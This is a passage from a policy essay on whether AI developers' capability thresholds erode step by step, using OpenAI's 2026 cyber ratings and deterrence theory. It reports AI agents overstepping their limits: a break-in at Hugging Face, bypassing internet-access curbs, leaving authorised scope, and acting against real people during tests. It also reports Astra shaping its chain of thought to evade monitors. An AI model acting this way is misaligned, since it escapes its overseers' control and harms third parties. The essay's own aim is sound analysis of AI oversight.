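The arithmetic above assumes that people see each step but compare it with the wrong thing. They may also fail to notice a slow change. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reports four laboratory studies in which participants approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in jars of coins. Participants were less likely to object when the estimators' cheating grew gradually than when it appeared all at once. The researchers attributed at least part of the difference to a failure to notice slow changes.

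This evidence needs some caution because Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after an investigation concluded that she had committed research misconduct in other work, though she denies it. The finding would be more convincing with a close replication by an independent team.

By contrast, in an experiment on people's own conduct, participants were more likely to commit severe bribery when the opportunity came all at once than when they had started with smaller bribes (Köbis et al., 2017, *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*). Together, the studies suggest that gradual steps may help a company get past its overseers without making its own staff more willing to take a big risk. The comparison with AI is loose, because a regulator can keep a written record of every release and doesn't have to rely on noticing changes.

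### Telling creep from learning

A company may also loosen a limit for good reasons. Its safeguards may have improved, or its early fears may have been wrong. Outsiders can distinguish this from threshold creep by checking the reason the company gives, when it makes the change, and whether its limits ever become stricter.

When a company changes a threshold because it has learned something, its reason should concern the danger or the safeguards, and should still make sense if it had no competitors. In 2024 Anthropic replaced a threshold for models that could copy themselves and gather resources with a "checkpoint" that only prompts further tests. It had concluded that these abilities, at the levels it first considered, didn't require stronger safeguards. That conclusion may be wrong, but others can test it. The February 2026 rewrite rested largely on what competitors might do, so it gave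 no reason to think the danger was smaller.

Evidence about safeguards can justify a looser limit in the same way. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for finding ways around its protections and compared it with public contests to get past its biological weapons filters, which it ran between April and September 2026. Anthropic reported that the system met the goal of matching or beating the contestants. A company that loosened a limit after such a test would have a stronger case than one that pointed to a rival's release, although Anthropic judged its own success.

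The timing is suspicious when a company loosens a limit just as it is about to restrict a model. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it applied that standard to a model for the first time. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated research, and two weeks later it replaced the whole policy. But timing alone can't show why a company loosened a limit, because companies also learn the most about a rule when they first have to apply it. In 2024, for example, Anthropic finished a set of tests three days after its three-month deadline and then extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed tests.

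A company that sets thresholds under uncertainty will set some too high and others too low, so learning should lead it to tighten some limits and loosen others. If each revision were equally likely to tighten or loosen a limit, the chance of eight in a row loosening it would be only 1 in 256. Anthropic's record is mixed. It added a threshold for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and in April 2026 it let its trust request outside reviews of its risk reports. In July 2026 it began requiring itself to disclose every redaction, but it also stopped promising fully unredacted reports to all staff with regular clearance. Counting revisions gives each one equal weight, but dropping the promise to pause outweighs several smaller improvements.

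OpenAI's standards began to tighten after the Hugging Face incident, which showed that isolating a model from the internet wasn't enough on its own. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that the company now requires stronger evidence of a model's good behaviour throughout training, and that it has held back its model GPT-6.1 Astra.

Some revisions are hard to classify. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified when it would consider AI research automated enough to cross its threshold. Suppose AI capabilities used to improve by ten points a year, but other sources of progress are drying up, so without help from AI they would now improve by only four. If AI keeps the rate at ten, progress is two and a half times as fast as it would be without AI, but Anthropic wouldn't count the threshold as crossed, because progress is no faster than before. Its reason is that it wants to catch runaway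 improvement, and a steady rate isn't that. But Anthropic made this revision while Claude was taking over a rapidly growing share of its research, and the baseline it chose, the past rate of progress, makes the threshold harder to reach.

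## The cyber-capability thresholds of AI developers as a test case

Hacking is a good place to look for threshold creep because OpenAI wrote down its limits before its models reached them, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the models since. AISI often gets access to new models before their launch.

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. High covers models that could give attackers meaningful help. Under OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal. A model at High needs extra safeguards, and a model at Critical needs stronger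 ones during development as well as before release, but neither level is a ban.

AISI builds simulated company networks, known as cyber ranges, tells models to attack them, and records how far they get. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes The Last Ones, a range that requires a 32-step attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results for Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. Both networks are small and have nobody defending them. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers Zero Energy, a range with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

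The first model launched at High was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) states that the company had no definitive evidence that the model reached that level but could not rule it out. GPT-6 Astra became the first Critical model in September, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) described it as the most capable model the company had "broadly deployed". In November OpenAI also rated GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model for security researchers, as Critical (NDTV, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber With 'Critical' Cybersecurity Rating*). It gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating that month (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

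| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 February | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, as a precaution |
| April | AISI reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| May | AISI reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finishes The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finishes The Last Ones in 3 of 10 |
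| 7 August | OpenAI "cannot rule out" that Astra is Critical |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirms that Astra is Critical and reserves its advanced cyber features for a small group of testers at first |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 5 November | NDTV reports that OpenAI has released GPT-6 Cyber, rated Critical, to a small group of vetted customers |
| Mid-November | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra, also rated Critical, according to Constantin |
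| 1 December | AISI reports that both Astra models solve Zero Energy in every completed run, and that the older GPT-5.6 Sol never does |

### How large the steps were

Several of these steps were too large to call marginal. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows nearly sixfold in a year, compared with less than threefold at the eight-month doubling time AISI had estimated the previous November. AISI then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially outperformed both trends. It spent five months building the Zero Energy range and, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all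 12 runs.

A test that counts only complete successes can make steady progress look like a leap, though. If an attack requires 30 consecutive steps, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the attack in about 4% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 74%. When AISI counted completed steps on The Last Ones instead of full completions, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of 32 and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16, which is a clear gain but looks much less like a sudden break.

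Capability also rose without a new model. In May, AISI tested a later version of the Mythos Preview it had tested in April. The later version finished The Last Ones six times and the earlier one three times. That difference could have been luck, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had not. A regulator that examines only new releases would miss a step like this.

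### A line drawn in advance

OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, and the current version dates from 2025, before any of the models in the table. The company therefore didn't set its thresholds to fit a model it was about to sell, but it still had to decide when a model had reached them. OpenAI described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below the High threshold, and expected models to reach High in the near future. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* gives the same assessment of GPT-5.2-Codex, although its cyber skills were significantly stronger.

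OpenAI stopped rating its models just below the line with GPT-5.3-Codex. If the threshold had been creeping, the company would have kept issuing such verdicts as each model improved a little on the last. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called GPT-5.3-Codex "our first model that hits 'high'", which was more definite than the system card. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-5.2-Codex also belonged above the line, but when OpenAI was in doubt in February, it chose caution.

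The Critical rating was a harder test for OpenAI because it required stricter safeguards, and the company had some grounds for avoiding it. Both conditions for Critical mention well-protected, or "hardened", systems. Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026), found that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. OpenAI relied instead on its own expert assessments, in which Astra had built working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, and rated the model Critical.

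AISI concluded in December that its results supported the rating, but Zero Energy is an imperfect substitute for a real company. The simulated network was small and had no security team watching it, and the testers had switched off the models' safeguards and some of the Windows protections, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a setup error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI still regards the results as a minimum, since the models might do better with larger budgets or a human guide.

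### Who pointed to competitors

In its August and September posts about Astra, OpenAI compared the model with its own earlier ones, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, and didn't justify the release by what other companies were doing. It raised its safeguards instead of invoking the matching clause in its framework.

People outside the companies did compare the models. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it started an initiative worth more than $100 million to secure important software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics accused Anthropic of exaggerating, partly because GPT-5.5 did about as well on various cyber tests. The cyber range results fit that argument fairly well. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones as often as the first version of Mythos Preview had a few weeks earlier, and AISI concluded that the gains were not limited to one family of models, according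 to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

But that is also how a baseline shifts, because the sceptics treated the second model as a reason to worry less about the first. They may have been right that Anthropic overstated the danger, but the existence of GPT-5.5 isn't evidence that it did.

OpenAI runs a milder version of the same risk when it uses its own models as a baseline. The company reported that Astra refused more harmful requests than Sol and received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation. The safeguards improved, but a comparison with Sol can't establish whether they are good enough for a much more skilled model.

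### Safeguards and pauses

The High rating in February had fairly modest consequences. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes how the company trained GPT-5.3-Codex to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automatic monitors to send suspicious traffic to a less capable model. For Astra, OpenAI added a stricter setting for accounts it considers risky and a system that checks the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. It also tightened security around its own training and testing.

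In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get past the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. If an attacker made ten independent attempts, at least one would succeed about 59% of the time against Astra and more than 99% of the time against Sol. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection that should catch some of them. The improvement was large, but a persistent attacker still had a reasonable chance of getting past Astra's refusals.

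OpenAI also slowed its own work, which is the strongest evidence against creep. After some of its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, it paused certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on 28 August. In August it paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face incident and the evidence that Astra might be Critical. A capability threshold therefore contributed to a slowdown before Astra had harmed anyone.

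In September OpenAI halted further work with its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Reuters reported the same month, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

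OpenAI did not let every small step through, since it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. But it did so because of how the model behaved, so the decision doesn't show that the company would hold back a well-behaved model for being too good at hacking. The interruption was also short, with GPT-6.2 Astra going on sale about seven weeks after the news. Anthropic's training delay in November lasted six weeks.

One safeguard became weaker as the models improved. OpenAI's monitors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes while working. OpenAI found that Astra could control this text better than Sol could and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. Astra was also less likely than Sol to break security rules, so the overall risk may have fallen, but OpenAI now depends more on this weaker safeguard.

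Access to the specialised cyber models is also widening by steps. OpenAI first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its programme for authorised security work, because of concern that the model could greatly strengthen attacks in the wrong hands (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). On the same day, the company opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to everyone in the programme, and it planned to do the same with GPT-6 Cyber within weeks.

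If OpenAI repeats this pattern, each launch will look cautious while more and more people gain access to any given level of cyber capability. The company has a reasonable defence, because vetted security staff need these tools most. NDTV reports that OpenAI researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser that its maker, Mozilla, classed as high severity. Mozilla has begun releasing fixes.

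### The months that a restriction buys

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber tasks by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The clearest example is GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model for which OpenAI invoked its High level. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June, did about as well on AISI's shorter tasks as GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, both from February. OpenAI's protections for GPT-5.3-Codex therefore delayed general access to that level of skill by about four months. On AISI's longer ranges, GLM-5.2 only matched a closed model from November 2025, though AISI considers this comparison weaker because it has few such ranges. The safeguards on the recent open models hardly hindered the testers, and the models were cheaper to run.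 A long attempt on a range cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with the comparable Claude models.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot introduced in July, narrowed the gap with the newest closed models, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by AISI and its American counterpart, found it still significantly weaker. The Decoder reported that K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 and helped with attacks without refusing.

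AISI describes the lag as a short window in which defenders can prepare. If they need five months to fix the flaws that a new model can find, a seven-month lag leaves them two months to spare, but a four-month lag leaves attackers a month to use an open model against unrepaired systems. If the July estimate held for GPT-6 Astra, a comparable open model would appear between early January and early April 2027. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), working from a lag of four to six months, expects one in 2027, according to Help Net Security. AISI warned that its July estimate doesn't predict whether open models will reproduce the larger jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

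A shorter lag also strengthens the argument for loosening restrictions on closed models. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* reports that some security researchers already complain that OpenAI's limits on its programme for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. They have a point, and a company that loosened its restrictions for this reason each time an open model caught up would produce threshold creep even if everyone acted in good faith.

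### How governments responded

The British government responded to the Zero Energy result within a day, but its advice was for potential victims of an attack. Haigh advised organisations to repair flaws within hours and to assume that any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. He thought the newest models could perhaps break into some British company networks on their own, but warned that the test did not prove they could reliably defeat any well-protected one. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying the tools to resist such attacks already exist. The day before AISI published, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said the world was at a "tipping point" and promised to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda next year, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity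 test* (2026).

AISI spent four days testing an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra and finished on 13 November, about a week before the launch. It published the results about two weeks after the launch. The two institutes published their joint study of Kimi K3 earlier in the process, while Moonshot was still preparing to release the weights. In each case the authorities reported on the model's skill and imposed no penalty.

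Incidents drew more pointed responses. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, as Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026). AISI paused its own highest-risk cyber tests after agents in one of them took sustained action against real people. It resumed most of the tests only after tightening its controls, as it explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

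The US Federal Trade Commission's inquiry doesn't fit neatly into either group. An official confirmed on 30 September that it covered Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, according to Reuters in *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Axios, in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the break-in can't have prompted it. It doesn't appear to respond to any single release either. An inquiry into the whole industry at least suits the problem of collective erosion, since it doesn't depend on finding one developer whose step was large enough to punish.

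AI-assisted attacks have hit the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. Engadget reported that some of the British department's online services were down for days. Such attacks can be hard to trace to one company's model, so they may increase pressure on the whole industry without giving any government a reason to penalise a particular developer.

### Whether the cyber thresholds crept

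Judging by the evidence from 2026, OpenAI did not loosen its cyber thresholds. The company announced both crossings itself, gave its models the higher rating when the evidence was uncertain, and accepted delays. This is better conduct than the theory of small steps predicts, and it came in a year of intense competition.

But the thresholds didn't keep the industry below any level of hacking skill, and OpenAI didn't design them to. Its models went from the first High rating to the first Critical one in seven months, and the framework permitted every release along the way. The framework's protection depends on whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI makes that judgement, so creep could occur in it without any change in the ratings. AISI's tests can't show whether the safeguards are sufficient, because the institute switched them off.

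The public record also can't show whether OpenAI's managers discussed competitors in private, how many attacks the safeguards prevented, or whether another company would have released an Astra-like model if OpenAI had waited. It covers one company's thresholds over ten months, so it reveals little about developers that publish less. Creep is hardly an issue for governments yet, because no penalty follows when a model finishes one of AISI's ranges.

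OpenAI's rewrite of its framework, which Axios reported in August, will be a harder test. Any change to the definition of Critical, or to the safeguards it requires, will come when the company already has three Critical models available to customers.

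## Must a deterrer punish small steps?

No government penalised a developer in 2026 just because its new model was better at hacking than the last one. That may have been sensible in each case, since a single penalty would probably have added little safety. But a government can be right to overlook each release and still end up with a series of releases that it would have made large sacrifices to prevent. Whether it should act early depends on where in the series the danger lies and whether it has a response proportionate to a small step.

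### The case for punishing early

The argument for punishing the first step starts from consistency. Suppose a regulator ignores a model that scores 47 on the hacking test because two points are too few to matter. The next model scores 49, another two points higher, so the same reason applies, and it will still apply at 63. If the regulator wants to punish a later step, it must explain how that step differs from the ones it ignored. It doesn't have this problem at the first step, because nobody can cite a precedent yet.

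Ignored steps also change what others expect. In the Army War College podcast, recorded a few months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the American officer Brandon Colas noted that Ukraine's supporters had already crossed many of Russia's declared red lines. Russia had not responded, so he concluded that it lacked either the ability or the will to stop them.

Waiting can also make a response harder. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, describe the European powers of the 1930s as choosing each year between fighting Hitler at once and appeasing him. They let Germany rearm and then accepted its occupation of the Sudetenland. By 1940 Germany was very strong, and Britain fought because it feared that Germany would become stronger still. AI has a milder version of this problem, since a model is harder to withdraw once hospitals and software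 firms depend on it.

The example of the 1930s is persuasive partly because everyone knows how the decade ended. Maass uses it in *Salami Tactics*, but he says people have often stretched the comparison with Munich too far. The wider record is less alarming. In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) counted 36 seizures of islands since 1918, and only the Argentine seizure of the Falklands led to a war. The same state rarely made repeated small seizures, so a government that tolerated one usually didn't face a long series of others.

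### The self-torturer

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* uses the term "dynamic choice problem" for cases in which each choice in a series seems to suit a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly. The best-known example is Quinn's (1990) *The puzzle of the self-torturer*.

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Quinn imagines a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 to 1,000, and each setting adds so little current that he can't feel the difference between one setting and the next. Once a week he may either stay where he is or move up one setting and receive $10,000. He can never move back, although he may try other settings each week before deciding. Moving up always looks like the right choice, because he gets $10,000 and feels no worse. If he moves up every week, he ends up with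 $10 million and so much pain that he would gladly return the money to go back to 0. Quinn suggests that most of us have something in common with this man, because we like to eat but also care about our appearance.

A regulator that lets a release pass is in a similar position. It avoids the trouble of enforcement, the public gets a useful product, and nobody can measure the extra harm. If the developer has published the model's weights, the regulator can't undo the release either.

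Quinn's solution is for the man to choose a reasonable stopping point before he starts and keep to it. Suppose he picks 300. When he gets there, the offer to move to 301 will look as good as the earlier offers did, so he needs a reason to refuse it. Quinn thought that a reasonable plan remains binding unless the man learns something it didn't anticipate. The philosopher Michael Bratman gave a different reason, which is that the man should expect to regret abandoning his plan, because keeping to it is his best chance of avoiding a slide into unbearable pain.

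White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, objects that neither answer covers a man who never made a plan. He has broken no resolution, but he has plainly gone wrong if he reaches 1,000. White proposes that the man ask at each step whether it could have been part of a plan that was reasonable at the start. When deciding whether to move from 300 to 301, he would then compare 301 with every other setting he could have stopped at, including 0, and not only with 300.

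Since neighbouring settings feel the same, White borrows the philosopher Erik Carlson's method of comparing settings far enough apart to feel different. A government could use this method too. In an invented example, each release is worth 1 to the public, and nobody can measure the harm a single release adds. But researchers can measure the total harm after every fifth release, and they expect it to be 2 after five releases, 9 after ten and 22 after fifteen.

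The public is therefore ahead by 3 after five releases and by 1 after ten, but behind by 7 after fifteen. A government that judges one release at a time sees a gain of 1 and no measurable harm, so it carries on to fifteen. A government that compares the totals stops at five, and it doesn't need to know which later release would have been one too many.

In *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman think that the man need not have made a mistake at any particular step. They think his goal of a fairly painless life is vague, so no single refusal is essential to it, although he has to refuse at some point. He may refuse the money at any step, in their view, even though accepting it looks better at that moment. White replies that this doesn't tell him when refusing makes sense. A regulator would have the same problem, because it would be permitted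 to punish any release but have no particular reason to punish the one in front of it.

A plan made in advance is more useful, but it assumes the planner can see far enough ahead. White applies his rule only when the person could foresee the choices well enough to plan for them and nothing relevant has changed unexpectedly. The self-torturer knows the dial, the payments and the pain, but a government that set a limit on AI in 2023 knew much less about the models of 2026, so it would have good reasons to revise its plan. Each justified revision also gives developers a chance to argue for a looser limit on weaker grounds.

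### Reasons to let a small step pass

Punishing an adversary before it crosses a line can weaken the threat meant to stop it from crossing. In February 2022, with Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, argued against imposing sanctions before an invasion. They wanted Russia to face the heaviest sanctions if it invaded and the lightest if it didn't, because overly aggressive threats can reduce an adversary's incentive to comply.

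The same logic applies to a developer. Suppose it would gain 3 by crossing a threshold. If a regulator fines it 6 for crossing and nothing for coming close, crossing leaves it 3 worse off, so it stays below. If the regulator has already fined it 5 for coming close and can fine it no more than 6 in total, crossing adds only 1 to the fine, so it crosses. The United States held back its main sanctions in 2022, and Russia invaded three weeks later. Holding back penalties therefore doesn't guarantee success, though we can't tell from one case whether earlier sanctions would have worked better.

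A regulator that responds to small steps will also punish more developers who did nothing wrong. Suppose 10 of every 100 releases cross a line, and a test catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 9 of the other 90. More than half of the penalties then fall on innocent developers. Making the test sensitive enough to catch small steps usually adds false alarms.

Punishing small steps also risks escalation, since a state, unlike most companies, can hit back. Altman and Powers warn that public threats can provoke their targets to resist instead of backing down. A state that punished every small advance by a rival's AI projects would run this risk repeatedly for very small stakes.

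When several governments could respond, each may wait for another to do it. Suppose responding leaves a government 4 units worse off but spares every government, including that one, a loss of 6. A government on its own would respond, because it would gain 2. If there are three governments, each would prefer that another respond. Suppose they can't agree on who should do it, and each responds just often enough that the others do equally well by responding or waiting. Each then responds about 18% of the time, and there is a 54% chance that nobody does. With ten governments, that chance rises to 64%.

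The history of island seizures fits this pattern. Altman found that in the last century no third country fired a shot to defend the victim of one. But those countries may have cared little about the islands, in which case they weren't waiting for someone else to act.

### Where the danger lies

The argument from consistency assumes that later steps are no different from the first. Whether that is true depends on how the harm is spread over the steps. In this illustration, with invented numbers, the deterrer loses 50 if a series of ten steps leads to disaster. It loses 4 each time it responds to a step, and a response stops that step 80% of the time but has no effect on later steps.

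Suppose everyone knows that only the tenth step is dangerous. Responding to the first nine would be a waste because they do no harm. Responding to the tenth saves 0.8 × 50 = 40 on average, and the deterrer should clearly do it. The consistency argument fails here because the tenth step is different from the others. But waiting leaves the deterrer only one attempt, which fails one time in five.

Now suppose the dangerous step is equally likely to be any of the ten. The first step has a 1 in 10 chance of causing the disaster, so a response prevents an average loss of 0.8 × 5 = 4, exactly equal to the loss from responding. If the deterrer lets the step pass and nothing happens, nine steps remain, so the second has a 1 in 9 chance of causing the disaster and a response prevents an average loss of 4.4. Each harmless step makes the next one more dangerous, although a record of them is likely to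 make people feel safer.

In the remaining case, every step carries the same 5% chance of disaster. A response then saves 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 on average, so responding is never worthwhile. The overall chance of disaster is still about 40%, because the chance of getting through all ten steps safely is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

| Where the danger lies | Saved at step 1 | Saved at step 2 | Saved at step 5 | Saved at step 9 | Saved at step 10 | When a response costing 4 pays |
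|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be at step 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | Only at step 10 |
| Equally likely at any step | 4 | 4.4 | 6.7 | 20 | 40 | From step 2, after breaking even at step 1 |
| A 5% chance at every step | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Never |

Tenenbaum and Raffman draw a similar distinction with smoking. Each cigarette might add a little damage to the lungs until the total causes cancer, or each might carry the same tiny chance of triggering a harmful mutation. If the damage accumulates, a smoker who weighs it properly might reach a point where the next cigarette isn't worth it. If the chance is always the same, every decision is identical, and a smoker whose preferences don't change never gets a new reason to stop.

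A deterrer facing a constant 5% chance is not making the self-torturer's mistake, however. If it responded to all ten steps separately, it would lose about 38 to avoid losing about 15, so by its own standards it does better to accept the 40% risk. The better choice would change if the disaster meant a loss of more than 100, because responding would then be worthwhile at every step, including the first. It would also change if a successful response to the first step discouraged at least three of the nine later ones.

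The middle row of the table depends on being sure that one of the ten steps is dangerous. If there is only an even chance that the ten include a dangerous step, the chance of disaster is 5% at the first step and rises only to 9% at the tenth, where a response saves 3.6, so responding is never worthwhile. Two officials who agree on everything else can therefore disagree about early punishment if only one of them is certain that a dangerous step exists.

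The benefits lost by preventing a release are another reason to wait. If the public would gain 2 from each release, a response that succeeds 80% of the time loses an additional 1.6 on average, which brings the total loss from responding to 5.6. If the danger is equally likely at any step, responding is then worthwhile from the fourth step instead of the second.

Different AI risks probably belong in different rows. Help with biological weapons may become dangerous at some unknown point, when a model can first get an untrained person past the hardest part. Everyday fraud seems closer to the case of accumulating damage, since each better model might add more victims without causing any single disaster. Nobody has a reliable estimate of these chances, so the illustration can show which facts matter but not what a regulator should do about a particular model.

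### Penalties small enough to use

A constant 5% risk isn't worth fighting if the deterrer loses 4 at each step it fights, but a regulator that would lose only 0.5 by imposing a fine, and would stop the step just as often, would do well to fine every step. Much of the dispute about early punishment is therefore about how much the deterrer loses by punishing.

A fine deters a developer if its size, multiplied by the chance of having to pay it, is greater than what the developer gains. Suppose a company would make $10 million by releasing a model early, and there is a 25% chance that the regulator will fine it for the breach. A fine of $30 million costs the company $7.5 million on average, so it goes ahead. A fine above $40 million stops it. If the regulator could double the chance to 50%, a fine above $20 million would be enough.

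Delay weakens the fine. If the company discounts future payments by 10% a year and the case takes three years, a $40 million fine deters it only as much as an immediate fine of about $29 million. The regulator would need a fine of about $55 million to match the effect of an immediate $40 million fine.

When a fine is large enough, the regulator rarely has to collect it. If every company holds back, the law never punishes anybody, and critics may conclude that it does nothing. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, found this problem with nuclear sanctions. Since the late 1970s, when the United States made its threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions have failed to halt weapons programmes that were already under way. Miller argues that the policy has nevertheless worked, but that selection effects hide its success. The governments that gave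 way to the threat are missing from the record, as are the land grabs that states considered and dropped.

The same reasoning can excuse a useless law, since a regulator that never looks for violations will also have an empty record. A better test is whether companies change their plans when the fine or the chance of detection changes.

A regulator that can't examine every release can pick some at random. If it inspects one release in four and makes the fine four times as large, it does a quarter of the work and the expected penalty stays the same. The method stops working when a company can't afford the fine. A start-up worth $30 million can't pay more than that, so the regulator must catch it more than a third of the time to deter it from a step worth $10 million. Random inspection can also seem unfair, because two companies may do the same thing and only one of them pays.

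Chance can also make a very large threat usable. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance*, a 2025 article in *International Organization*, explains why states can't deter every challenge by threatening a nuclear first strike. No state would intentionally launch one against a rival that could strike back unless its own existence were at stake. But a state might take an action that carries a small risk of war.

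Suppose each side would lose 100 in a conflict. A challenger wants to take ten steps, and with each one it would gain 1 and the deterrer would lose 1. The deterrer won't start a conflict and lose 100 to protect 10, and the challenger knows it. But the deterrer might accept a 2% risk of conflict, an average loss of 2, to protect all 10. If the challenger expects to face that risk at each step, it would lose 2 on average to gain 1, so it stops.

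Schwarz and Sonin studied threats of this sort in a model in which a stronger country demands payments from a weaker one. They found that a threat that can be divided, or carried out with some probability, can give far more bargaining power than a single all-or-nothing threat. They also consider a manager whose only penalty is to fire a worker. The worker then has to do just enough to make keeping him as good for the manager as firing him. A manager who can impose very small penalties can get more effort, and may never have to impose any.

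Part of the explanation is that a divided threat is not used up. Schwarz and Sonin note that someone who can inflict harm only a fixed number of times can't extract payment if carrying out the threat also hurts him. He has nothing to gain by carrying out his last threat, so nobody believes it, and by the same reasoning nobody believes the one before it. A regulator that can repeat small penalties without limit avoids this problem because no penalty is the last.

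Their result is limited as evidence for deterrence. The model is about extortion, and applying it to a regulator assumes that a threat works the same way whether the person making it wants money or restraint. The result also shows only that such an outcome is possible, since the weaker side pays nothing if it believes the threat is empty.

There is little direct evidence on whether small penalties stop small steps. Scholars of nuclear red lines have asked for more research on how incremental punishments work against incremental violations. The recent article on chance deals with rivals who risk nuclear war, a very different situation from a regulator fining a company. The case for graduated penalties in AI therefore rests mainly on theory.

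Rewards can also come in small units. In Schwarz and Sonin's model, a steady stream of payments keeps the peace better than one large payment, because a country that has already received everything has no reason to keep the agreement. Suppose a developer would gain 10 by crossing a threshold. If a government pays it 12 at once to hold back, it can take the money and cross anyway. Suppose instead that the government pays 1.2 a year for as long as the developer holds back, and the developer values each year's payment at nine-tenths of the one before. The payments are still worth 12 in total, but the developer loses the remaining ones if it crosses. The government would have to keep paying, though, and other developers might threaten to cross in order to be paid too.

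### Blocking a step or undoing it

In *Salami Tactics*, Maass advises relying less on threats of military retaliation and more on denial, which means making the step difficult or unrewarding. A country can fortify a disputed place, watch it closely and prepare to slow an invader down. The aim is to leave the decision to escalate with the aggressor. Maass gives the example of NATO's 2016 decision to send battalions to Poland and the Baltic states. He thinks such forces work better if they can help with local defence than if they merely signal that an attack would bring in the rest of the alliance.

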